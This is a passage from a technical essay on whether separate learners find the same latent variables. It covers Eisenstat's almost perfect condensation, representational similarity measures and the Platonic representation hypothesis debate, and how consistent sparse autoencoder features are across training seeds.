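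Both learners must assign the same joint distribution to the givens, whatever questions are chosen. In the million-bit channel example, Alice can file the string under both ends, and Bob can file the two strings separately. Each scores nearly perfectly under their own distribution, but Alice's shared latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Condensation therefore doesn't solve the problem of tiny mixtures.

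### Almost perfect condensation

Eisenstat's definition of almost perfect condensation, the looser standard for cases like the coin, uses a number of latents $k$, a threshold $t$ and an error $\epsilon$. It has three conditions:

1. At most $k$ latents vary. The rest are constant.
2. If a question set $A$ contains more than $t$ of the givens in $B$, then $H(Y_{\supseteq B}\mid X_A)\le\epsilon$. This is the reconstruction condition.
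3. If $U$ and $V$ are sets of scopes that also contain every larger scope in the model, then $I(Y_U;Y_V\mid Y_{U\cap V})\le\epsilon$. This is the Markov condition, which requires the latents in common to explain nearly all the dependence between two lists.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's models both meet these conditions. To exclude Bob's latent with scope $C$, we can ask about every given outside $C$. Alice's bundle at $B$ is nearly a function of the answers if more than $t$ of the givens in $B$ lie outside $C$. We can therefore exclude every such latent, and the only ones left are those whose scopes cover all but at most $t$ of the givens in $B$:

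$$H\big(Y_{\supseteq B}\,\big|\,\{Z_C:|B\setminus C|\le t\}\big)\le2k\epsilon.$$

With 20 latents and an error of 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.4 bits. The bound often overstates the error when there are many latents, because one question set can exclude several of them at once, as in the coin example.

Several of Bob's latents may remain if their scopes are similar. Eisenstat calls a model well separated if, for any two of its scopes, at least one contains more than $t$ givens that the other lacks. (Latents about a single given need a separate exemption, since two of them can never differ by that much.) How closely two almost perfect condensations must agree depends on which of them are well separated:

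| Well-separated models | Agreement between the shared latents |
|---|---|
| Both | Each of Alice's latents matches one of Bob's |
| Only Alice's | Each of Alice's latents matches a group of Bob's, and the groups do not overlap |
| Neither | A few of Bob's latents nearly determine each of Alice's, and the reverse |

Eisenstat has described these results informally, without publishing full statements or proofs. The one-to-one match probably also requires assuming that every latent adds information. Otherwise Alice could assign the topic of a hundred words to all of them and a copy of that topic to just the first fifty. The copy would meet all three conditions, but Bob might have no latent that matches it.

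A low conditioned score is a stronger requirement than conditions 2 and 3. If the gap is at most $g$ for every question set, both conditions hold with an error of $g$, and reconstruction needs only one given from the scope. Conversely, the Markov condition keeps the dependence part of the gap below $(k-1)\epsilon$. The reconstruction part is also small if the question set contains more than $t$ givens from each of the narrowest scopes that the clerk has to read. Models with private latents usually fail this test, because the scope of a private latent contains only one given. One remedy is to exclude from the score any uncertainty about latents whose scopes have too few givens in the question set.

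### Shared dice

Eisenstat's dice example shows how overlapping scopes can still produce a one-to-one match. Suppose five dice, coloured red, blue, green, white and black, come from a bag with a thousand kinds of biased dice. Someone rolls each of the ten possible pairs 10,000 times and reports only the 100,000 sums, which are the givens. Alice has a latent for each die's kind and a private latent for each sum.

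The scope of the red die's latent is the 40,000 sums that involve that die. The red die shares 10,000 of these with each of the other dice, so for any two dice, each has 30,000 sums that the other doesn't. From the sums of the red and blue dice, you can tell which two kinds are in the pair, but not which die is which. The sums of the red and green dice settle this, because the kind that appears in both pairs almost certainly belongs to the red die. A threshold of 15,000 sums guarantees that the red die appears with at least two partners, and is low enough to keep the scopes well separated.

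Now suppose Bob has an almost perfect condensation with the same scopes. Four question sets are enough to show that his latent for the red die nearly determines Alice's. The first contains the red die's sums with every partner except blue, so Bob doesn't read his latent for the blue die or his private latents for the red-blue sums to answer it. The other three sets leave out green, white and black in the same way. Bob's latent for the red die is the only one he reads for all four. Each set still contains 30,000 sums with three different partners, which leaves almost no uncertainty about the red die.

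If Bob replaced his latent for the red die with one that mixes the kinds of the red and blue dice, his model would fail the reconstruction condition. The red die's sums with the green, white and black dice contain no information about the blue die, so they could not determine the mixed latent. Factor analysis has no comparable condition, so it allows Bob to mix verbal and mathematical ability.

### Two trees for one random walk

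The random walk is harder because it has structure at every scale. Suppose a walk starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each of 1,024 steps, and the givens are the positions after each step. Alice's first latent is the position at step 512, and its scope is the whole walk. She then picks one step in each half and uses the position there as a latent whose scope is that half. Repeating this within each smaller interval gives a binary tree of intervals. Bob builds a different tree, which starts with step 400.

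Both models satisfy the Markov condition exactly, because once we know the position at some step, the walk before it is independent of the walk after it. But Alice's first latent doesn't match any large-scale latent of Bob's. Without any information, the position at step 512 has a standard deviation of 22.6. Suppose Bob's successive cuts around that step are at 400, 700, 540, 480 and 510. If the nearest known positions are $a$ steps before and $b$ steps after, the remaining variance is $ab/(a+b)$ on average, so the uncertainty falls as follows:

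| Positions known from Bob's tree | Standard deviation at step 512 |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 |
| Step 400 | 10.6 |
| Steps 400 and 700 | 8.4 |
| Also step 540 | 4.7 |
| Also step 480 | 3.9 |
| Also step 510 | 1.4 |

So five of Bob's latents nearly determine one of Alice's. Bob also records step 512 lower in his tree. That latent has the same value as Alice's but a very different scope, since it is a detail of a short interval.

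The definition of almost perfect condensation doesn't suit this example, because it counts how many givens a question covers and ignores where they are. Someone who knew every position except those in a 23-step gap around step 512 would have a typical error of 2.4 there. Knowing only every tenth position would keep the typical error to at most 1.6.

Eisenstat therefore proposes replacing the count with a more general relation that defines when a question set "almost contains" a scope. For the walk, this could mean that every step in the scope is within a distance $r$ of some step in the question set. The theorem then lets us exclude Bob's latents whose scopes are shorter than about $2r$, and his larger-scale latents nearly determine Alice's. This fits the few-to-one pattern, but someone has to choose the relation, and nothing so far shows that different learners would choose the same one.

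The picture of a tree raises a similar difficulty. The theorem can separate the latent for the whole tree from a branch's latent only if the tree's latent can be recovered from points that miss the branch. This works if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but if the branch is large, those points may not reveal the tree's shape.

The Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each tend to align with their neighbours, is a more difficult example. Near the model's critical temperature, large regions of aligned spins contain islands of opposite spins, which contain smaller islands, and so on. To describe these patterns, physicists replace blocks of spins with summary variables and repeat the process at larger scales. Different ways of forming the blocks give different latents. Nobody has worked out what the objectivity theorem implies about the relationship between two such schemes.

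### Natural latents inside condensations

Just as an exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation, an approximate one gives an approximate condensation if we file it under all the givens and each given under its own scope. For any set of questions, the gap between the score and the entropy is then at most the mediation error plus the redundancy error. For example, if we file the band for Carol's coin under both batches of flips, the gap is about 1 bit for a question about both batches, 0.4 bits for one about the second alone, and zero for one about the first alone.

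A condensation also yields natural latents, though usually weaker ones. For any group of givens, we can collect all the latents whose scopes include at least two of them. If the condensation's gaps are small, this collection nearly mediates between the givens. It is also nearly a function of the group with any one given removed, since each latent still has another given from the group in its scope. A latent with these two properties is a weak natural latent. Ordinary redundancy is stronger because it requires each given to determine the latent by itself.

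For two givens there is no difference, since removing one leaves only the other. For larger groups, if nearly all the information that the givens share is in latents whose scopes cover the whole group, the bundle at that group is an ordinary natural latent.

Suppose three gardens meet, and each pair is separated by a fence that is green or brown with equal probability. Each given is a garden, described by the colours of its two fences. Assigning each fence's colour to the two gardens that share it gives a perfect condensation. Any two gardens determine all three colours, so the colours together are a weak natural latent. But one garden determines only two of them, and no colour is visible from all three gardens. The only latent that every garden determines is a constant, which doesn't mediate between the gardens, so they have no ordinary natural latent.

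In the exact case, the objectivity theorem implies Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other. If we assign each natural latent to the set of all the givens, no latent has a larger scope, so each of the two must determine the other without any other latents. The theorem also applies when no single natural latent exists for all the givens. In the garden example, nothing varies at the scope of all three gardens, so the bundle for any two gardens is just the colour of the fence between them. Every perfect condensation must therefore have a separate latent for each of the three fences.

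## Do trained models have similar representations as a whole?

To test the objectivity theorem on a real network, researchers would first have to divide its activations into latents. In most experiments, researchers skip this step and compare all the activations of two networks given the same inputs. This can show that the networks organise the inputs similarly, but not that they use the same latents to do so.

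### Three measures of similarity

Suppose we record two networks' activations on the same $n$ inputs in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per unit. We then shift each column so that its mean is zero.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

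where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is close to 1 when the pairs of inputs with large inner products in one network also have large inner products in the other. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them in one direction does not. The directions with the most variation dominate the score, so two networks can have a high CKA and still disagree about finer details. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), CKA could match up the corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their starting weights, while several older measures failed.

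**Nearest-neighbour overlap** uses only the $k$ inputs that each network places closest to a given input $i$. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are these two sets, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\big|.$$

The score ignores exact distances and how the networks arrange inputs that are far apart. Two unrelated networks have an average overlap of $k/(n-1)$.

Suppose a vision model receives four photographs and a language model receives their captions. The photographs show a sleeping tabby, a jumping Siamese cat, a parked red truck and a moving blue truck. In both models, the cats are nearest to each other and so are the trucks, so the overlap for $k=1$ is 1. Now add a jumping tabby, a sleeping Siamese, a moving red truck and a parked blue truck. If the vision model gives more weight to posture and motion, the sleeping tabby's nearest neighbour is the sleeping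 Siamese. If the language model gives more weight to breed and colour, it is the jumping tabby. The models differ in the same way on every other photograph, so the overlap falls to 0, although neither model has changed. For $k=3$ the overlap is 1, because both models still place each cat closest to the other three cats and each truck closest to the other three trucks.

**Stitching** tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers take the first $i$ layers of a network $f$, add a small layer $h$, and continue with the layers of a network $g$ that come after its $j$th:

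$$F=g_{>j}\circ h\circ f_{\le i}.$$

They train only $h$. If $F$ then performs about as well as $g$, the early layers of $f$ contain the information that the late layers of $g$ use, in a form that $h$ can convert. When $h$ is a linear map plus a shift, rotation and stretching don't affect the result, and neither does any information in $f$ that $g$ doesn't use.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, keep $h$ very simple so that it can align the two networks but not improve them. Even so, a successful stitch can be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined late layers of one small image classifier to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer found activations that led to the same answers but differed from those the second network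 normally receives.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, on different data, or on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with pictures and sentences as shadows of the same world.

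*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* first compared 78 vision models by their nearest-neighbour overlap ($k=10$) on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did. However, 60 of the 78 models were versions of two network designs trained on dozens of different picture sets, many of them synthetic, so some of the variety among weak models may come from unusual training data.

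Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair of models, they measured how much the neighbours overlapped between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and reported the highest score. Language models that predicted text better had neighbours more like those of the vision models. But the scores reached only about 0.16, on a scale where chance is 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

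They suggest three causes of convergence:

1. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few.
2. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.
3. Networks favour simple solutions, and this preference may grow stronger with size.

These are plausible reasons for networks to become more similar, but they don't guarantee a unique result. Extra capacity cannot help a learner choose between representations that are equally good and equally simple, like the rotated solutions in factor analysis.

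Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world. The learners in this world are contrastive, which means that they learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from randomly chosen pairs. Under a smoothness condition, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}+c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability of the two observations occurring together and $c$ is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for text. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only descriptions therefore end up with the same inner products, apart from a constant. As a check on real data, the team arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and 20 colour words by their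 representations in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive similarities between colours.

Real pictures and captions don't carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that a photograph can hardly express a belief in free speech, and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a solar eclipse. They expect the agreement between representations to be limited by how much information the two kinds of data share, and they found that more detailed captions increased it. They also acknowledge that systems built for one narrow task may not converge, and that researchers may be pushing models towards human-like representations.

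### Correcting for width and depth

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score. Unrelated networks can score high on CKA. If two networks each have $d$ units whose activations are independent random numbers, their CKA on $n$ inputs is about $d/(n+d)$, which is about 0.5 for 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies this effect of width and a similar effect of depth. The reported score is the highest across all pairs of layers, so it is the best of 144 scores for two 12-layer networks and the best of 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. With more pairs, a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with size even if their representations were no more similar.

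To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that each picture was paired with a random one, and then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this at least 200 times and took a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

An original score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.2, while a perfect score would remain 1.

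Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another measure of overall shape fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models' representations seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker version of the Platonic claim, because two networks with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours.

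The evidence that neighbour overlap rises with performance is strong for this set of models, because the correction barely changes the trend. The evidence against global convergence is weaker. A correlation of 0.45 is well below 0.86 but not zero, and the correction may remove too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the threshold for a maximum over layers rises with the number of directions in which a model's activations vary. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without comparing any two. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

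### Larger and less tidy datasets

Another problem, suggested by the example of the cats and trucks, is that two models can agree on a photograph's ten nearest neighbours without agreeing about details. With only 1,024 pictures in the set, even the nearest ones may be only loosely related to the photograph.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding pictures and captions while keeping the original 1,024 as queries. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA:

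| Pictures to choose from | Overlap, $k=1$ | Overlap, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

When the number of neighbours, $k$, was kept at 1% of the dataset, the overlap stayed about the same as the dataset grew. The original test had also used about 1%, with ten neighbours out of 1,024. With a million pictures and $k=10$, better language models no longer had noticeably more overlap with the vision model, but they did again when $k$ was 1% of the dataset.

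Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed $k$ picks out closer neighbors in a larger dataset, so the fall is at least partly due to a change in what the test measures. This is true, and Koepke and colleagues describe the change similarly. But it can't fully explain the result, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 under the same conditions. Two models trained on the same kind of data agree about fine details much more than a vision model and a language model do.

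Shi and colleagues also examine a 2026 claim that vision and language models share a global structure called a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. In their tests, about 88% of the links shared by both models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour. Most of this apparently global agreement is therefore local agreement about nearest neighbours.

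Koepke and colleagues used photographs in labelled classes to distinguish coarse agreement from fine agreement. They gave each photograph a machine-written description of up to 500 words. Besides CKA, they calculated the rank correlation between two models' distances over all pairs of photographs, which depends on the full order of the distances. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the level between vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on the rank correlation. The rank correlation between vision and language models was 0.75 when the team kept only the three main directions of variation, and 0.55 when they included all of them. Longer descriptions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words.

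Six language models ordered the photographs within each class in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The smaller directions therefore held consistent details, not just noise, though the vision models organised those details differently. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several datasets and measures. Image and text representations match much more closely in the centres of clusters than in the arrangement within them, and the first ten principal components account for most of the similarity, except on the neighbour-overlap measure.

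In real data, a picture can also have many captions, and a caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues used data with about a dozen captions per picture or a dozen pictures per caption, the overlap fell, even when they counted any of the correct captions or pictures as a match. They treat the drop as a fault in the measure. If a dozen similar pictures share one caption, each picture's nearest neighbours are the other pictures in its group, but the caption's nearest neighbours have to be captions for pictures outside the group.

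The trend with performance has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original procedure with 55 language models, including many newer ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, and their overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. On two tests closer to predicting text, the old trend partly continued. The team held the vision model fixed, so that model might be limiting the overlap. The overlap levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the team did not test improving both kinds of model together.

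### Translating between models without matched texts

All these measures need matched inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method designed to translate between two text-embedding models without them. Text-embedding models turn a passage into a list of numbers for tasks such as search. The translator receives a collection of these lists from each model, without information about which lists come from the same text.

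An adapter $A_1$ converts the first model's lists into a shared format, a network $T$ processes them, and another adapter $B_2$ converts the result into the second model's format. The translation is therefore

$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,$$

and $A_2$, $T$ and $B_1$ translate in the other direction. Training has two main goals. A list translated into the other format and back should return to where it started, and a second network should be unable to distinguish translated lists from real ones.

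Neither goal is enough alone, because any invertible function can pass the round-trip test, and a translator could match the overall distribution while giving most texts the wrong lists. Both together can also fail if the distribution is symmetrical. For example, if each model's lists formed a round Gaussian cloud, the translator could rotate one cloud by any angle, reverse the rotation on the way back, and pass both tests with a wrong translation. The method can work only if the two clouds have similar shapes that are irregular enough to determine how they line up.

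A successful translation is therefore good evidence of shared geometry, and in one respect stronger evidence than a successful stitch, because the translator is trained without information about which points correspond. But translation can succeed even if the distances between points differ in the two models, since the adapters can bend the space. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), uses linear transformations, which allow much less freedom. Koepke and colleagues note that people often cite such translations as evidence of convergence, but object that the results come from restricted settings and don't extend to real-world data that mixes pictures and text. The embedding models were probably also trained on much of the same text, which could account for some of their shared geometry.

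### Separating data, architecture and objective

To find out why representations are similar, researchers need to change one thing at a time. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that little work has done this, and proposes varying the overlap between two models' datasets separately from the overlap between their tasks. Several other experiments have isolated, or nearly isolated, one of these causes.

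Networks can learn similar representations from different training examples. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 stitching experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which a network trained on photographs of objects remained accurate when joined to one trained on photographs of places. The experiment with diffusion models trained on separate sets of faces is a cleaner test, but it compared the images the models generated rather than their representations. In both experiments, the two datasets still had a lot in common. The sets of faces were random halves of one collection, so they had the same statistics, and edges and textures look much the same in photographs of objects and places.

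The training task affects a network's representations even when the images are the same. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used artificial images in which features such as shape and texture could vary separately, and trained different networks to report different features. Networks trained on the same task had the most similar representations, but even these did not always have the same geometry. Their similarity varied from task to task, and could be lower for tasks such as exclusive-or, which a network can solve in several ways that produce different distances between its internal representations.

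*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared existing vision models and found that the similarity of their representations depended mainly on the training objective. Models trained to match images with text formed one group, and most models trained on unlabeled images formed another. The models did not clearly group by architecture or size. However, only the image-text models had been trained on the largest datasets, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

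By contrast, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reported that recurrent networks trained on the same task grouped by architecture, under both CKA and a correlation-based measure. The two findings need not conflict. Architecture is one of the few differences left when every network has the same task and data. Among ready-made vision models, larger differences in data and objective could hide its effect.

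Theory also suggests that the answer depends on the measure. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of contrastive learning, two learners with different objectives converge on the same order of all distances as their data grows, but not on the same distances. The learners would therefore have perfect nearest-neighbour overlap but not perfect CKA. The theorem may not apply to models in practical use, because several of its predictions failed in Shi and colleagues' tests on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

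### Similar geometry, different latents

Two networks could agree perfectly on every measure in this section and still divide the inputs into different latents, as Alice and Bob do with the exam marks. Bob's latents are a rotation of Alice's, so their CKA is exactly 1, their nearest neighbours match for every $k$, and a linear stitching layer can convert one description into the other without error. Even the idealised proof of Huh and colleagues allows such rotations, because it fixes only inner products.

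The measures can also give a low score when the latents match. If Bob switches to Alice's verbal and mathematical abilities but records mathematical ability in units a thousand times smaller, his CKA with Alice falls to about 0.71, which is lower than when he used different latents. This assumes that the two abilities are independent and vary equally for Alice.

Assuming sparse latents is one way to choose between rotated descriptions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) contrasts dictionary learning, which assumes sparse latents, with methods that align whole representations and allow changes such as rotation and scaling. If most pupils were exceptional in only one of Alice's two abilities, Bob's description would usually need two nonzero numbers where Alice's needed one. A preference for sparse latents would then favour Alice's description, even though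 both give the same distances between pupils.

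## Do separate training runs find the same individual features?

Measures of overall geometry can't distinguish two abilities from a rotated mixture of them, so researchers have to compare latents one at a time to find out whether two training runs learned the same ones.

### Matching features one to one

The order of a model's latents is arbitrary, so the seventh latent in Alice's model need not correspond to the seventh in Bob's. Researchers usually measure the similarity between every latent in one model and every latent in the other, then look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. For $n$ latents with similarities $s_{ij}$, the average similarity under the best pairing $\pi$ is

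$$\frac1n\max_\pi\sum_{i=1}^n|s_{i,\pi(i)}|.$$

The absolute value allows for latents that match except for their sign. In variational autoencoders, the similarity is usually the correlation between two latents' values on the same data. In sparse autoencoders, each latent (or "feature") has a direction in the activation space of another network, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

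Suppose Alice's and Bob's runs each learn three latents, with these similarities:

| | Bob 1 | Bob 2 | Bob 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Alice 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Alice 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The best pairing joins Alice 1 to Bob 2, Alice 2 to Bob 1 and Alice 3 to Bob 3, for a total similarity of 2.2 and an average of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents match. Pairing Alice 1 with Bob 1 would use the highest similarity in the table, but it would leave Alice 2 with a poor partner, and the total would be at most 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.8. The number of possible pairings grows from six for three latents to more than three million for ten, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without checking them all.

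A simpler rule matches each of Alice's latents to the closest of Bob's, even if that one is already matched. This raises the average to 0.77, but it matches both Alice 1 and Alice 2 to Bob 1 and leaves Bob 2 unmatched.

An average can also be ambiguous, since 0.5 could mean that half the latents match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every latent matches halfway. The share of latents above a threshold distinguishes these cases, but it can be sensitive to the threshold. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 reduces the share from two thirds to zero.

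### Agreement between seeds as a sign of quality

Locatello and colleagues found that the seed had a large effect on how well a variational autoencoder separated the true factors, and that no score computed without labels reliably identified the good runs. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, try to identify them by comparing each run with others that have the same settings but different seeds. Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking, assumes that disentangled runs are all alike, while each entangled run is entangled in its own way. (They took the idea from Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families.)

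One reason to expect disentangled runs to agree comes from a 2019 analysis by Rolinek and colleagues. The basic training objective doesn't favour any particular rotation of the latents, but some implementation details of variational autoencoders push the decoder to behave like principal component analysis near each data point. Small changes in different latents then alter the picture in perpendicular directions, and the latents separate according to how much they alter it. Moving an object usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size should get separate latents in every run. Principal components are unique only if their variances differ, though, so this argument doesn't cover two factors that alter the picture by the same amount.

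The evidence that runs with entangled representations differ from one another is mostly empirical. Several earlier studies found that networks with the same design and task learned different internal representations, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory to explain why.

To compare two runs, the method finds each latent's strongest similarity, $r$, to any latent in the other run. It then divides $r^2$ by the sum of that latent's similarities to all latents in the other run. The results are averaged over both runs, ignoring latents that carry almost no information. In the table above, Alice 1 scores $0.81/1.8=0.45$, and the average for all six latents is also about 0.45. A perfect one-to-one match would score 1. A run's final score is the median of its comparisons with other runs.

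Duan and colleagues applied this method to 5,400 autoencoders of six kinds, including many that Locatello's team had trained. On two datasets with known factors, they compared their ranking with those of four supervised scores, which use the true factors. The average rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared runs across different settings. The supervised scores correlated with one another at only 0.67 on average, so a ranking without labels did nearly as well as could be expected. The method also needed few runs. For one kind of autoencoder, the correlation with a supervised score was 0.51 with five comparisons per run and 0.61 with 45.

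These results support the assumption that good runs resemble one another, at least for these autoencoders and simple pictures. They don't show that the data alone determined the latents, because every run shared the implementation details that favour certain directions. Duan and colleagues point out that colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and their method accepts whichever description the runs converge on. The ranking is also biased towards runs that find only some of the factors, because current autoencoders often separate a few factors more cleanly than they separate many. And it can't identify a single good run among bad ones, because no other run would resemble it.

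### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

A variational autoencoder has its own list of latents, but a language model doesn't come with one. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder to describe the language model's activations. It approximates an activation vector $x$ by

$$\hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,a_i+b,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)\ge0$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant vector. The list of directions is called the dictionary. In the original design, often called ReLU after the function that computes the strengths, training minimises

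$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second favours descriptions that use few features. For example, to reach the point (3, 4) with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. With the single direction (0.6, 0.8), it needs a strength of only 5. A dictionary that contains this direction has a lower loss if such points are common. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

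Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, varying only the seed. They matched features twice, once by the directions $a_i$ and once by the encoder vectors that detect each feature. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature in the other dictionary and both similarities were at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%.

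Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it predicted quite accurately when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

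Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. If each dictionary were a different sample from one fixed list of real features, larger dictionaries should overlap more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a network truly uses.

### Feature splitting

Part of the explanation may be that larger dictionaries often replace a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose Alice's dictionary has one direction for dogs, (1, 0), while Bob's has (1, 0.5) for large dogs and (1, −0.5) for small ones. Both of Bob's directions have a cosine similarity of 0.89 to Alice's. One-to-one matching can pair only one of them with Alice's direction, so the other has to pair with something unrelated, even though both dictionaries represent dogs.

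A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate lion feature does. If one run has a lion feature and another doesn't, their L features will also behave differently. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their dictionaries, but they suspect that the available test doesn't suit the part of the network they studied.

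### Higher agreement with other choices

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much higher consistency is possible. Their TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with about 16,000 features, had an average similarity of 0.80 after matching. This result isn't directly comparable with the figure of 42%, because Song and colleagues compared only the directions, used a smaller dictionary and studied a different part of the network. They also chose each design's settings to maximize agreement between runs, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result.

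Common features matched better than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.51 for features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the few active more than about 27,000 times. Song and colleagues used a language model to compare automatically written descriptions of paired features on a scale of 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. High similarity therefore usually means the paired features respond to similar things.

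Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If every activation is a combination of exactly $k$ features, and no two such combinations produce the same activation, then enough varied examples determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its features. The theorem they use guarantees this for a suitable set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features. For 16,384 features and $k=2$, that is about 36 quadrillion examples, though far fewer may be enough in practice. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which no dictionary for a real language model achieves.

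Their experiments with artificial data tested dictionaries of the wrong size. When there were 80 true features and room for 160, the dictionaries contained close matches for the true features (an average similarity of 0.95), but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 with each other. The first figure is based on only the best 80 features, while the second also includes the surplus ones, which need not match between runs. When there were 800 true features and room for only 80, similarity fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a low similarity between runs doesn't by itself show whether a dictionary is too large or too small.

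*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) obtained even higher agreement by restricting the directions. It summarised a vision model's activations as 32,000 cluster centres and required each direction to be close to a weighted average of them. For DINOv2, the average similarity between seeds rose from 0.54 with an ordinary TopK dictionary to 0.93 with the restricted version, with almost the same reconstruction quality.

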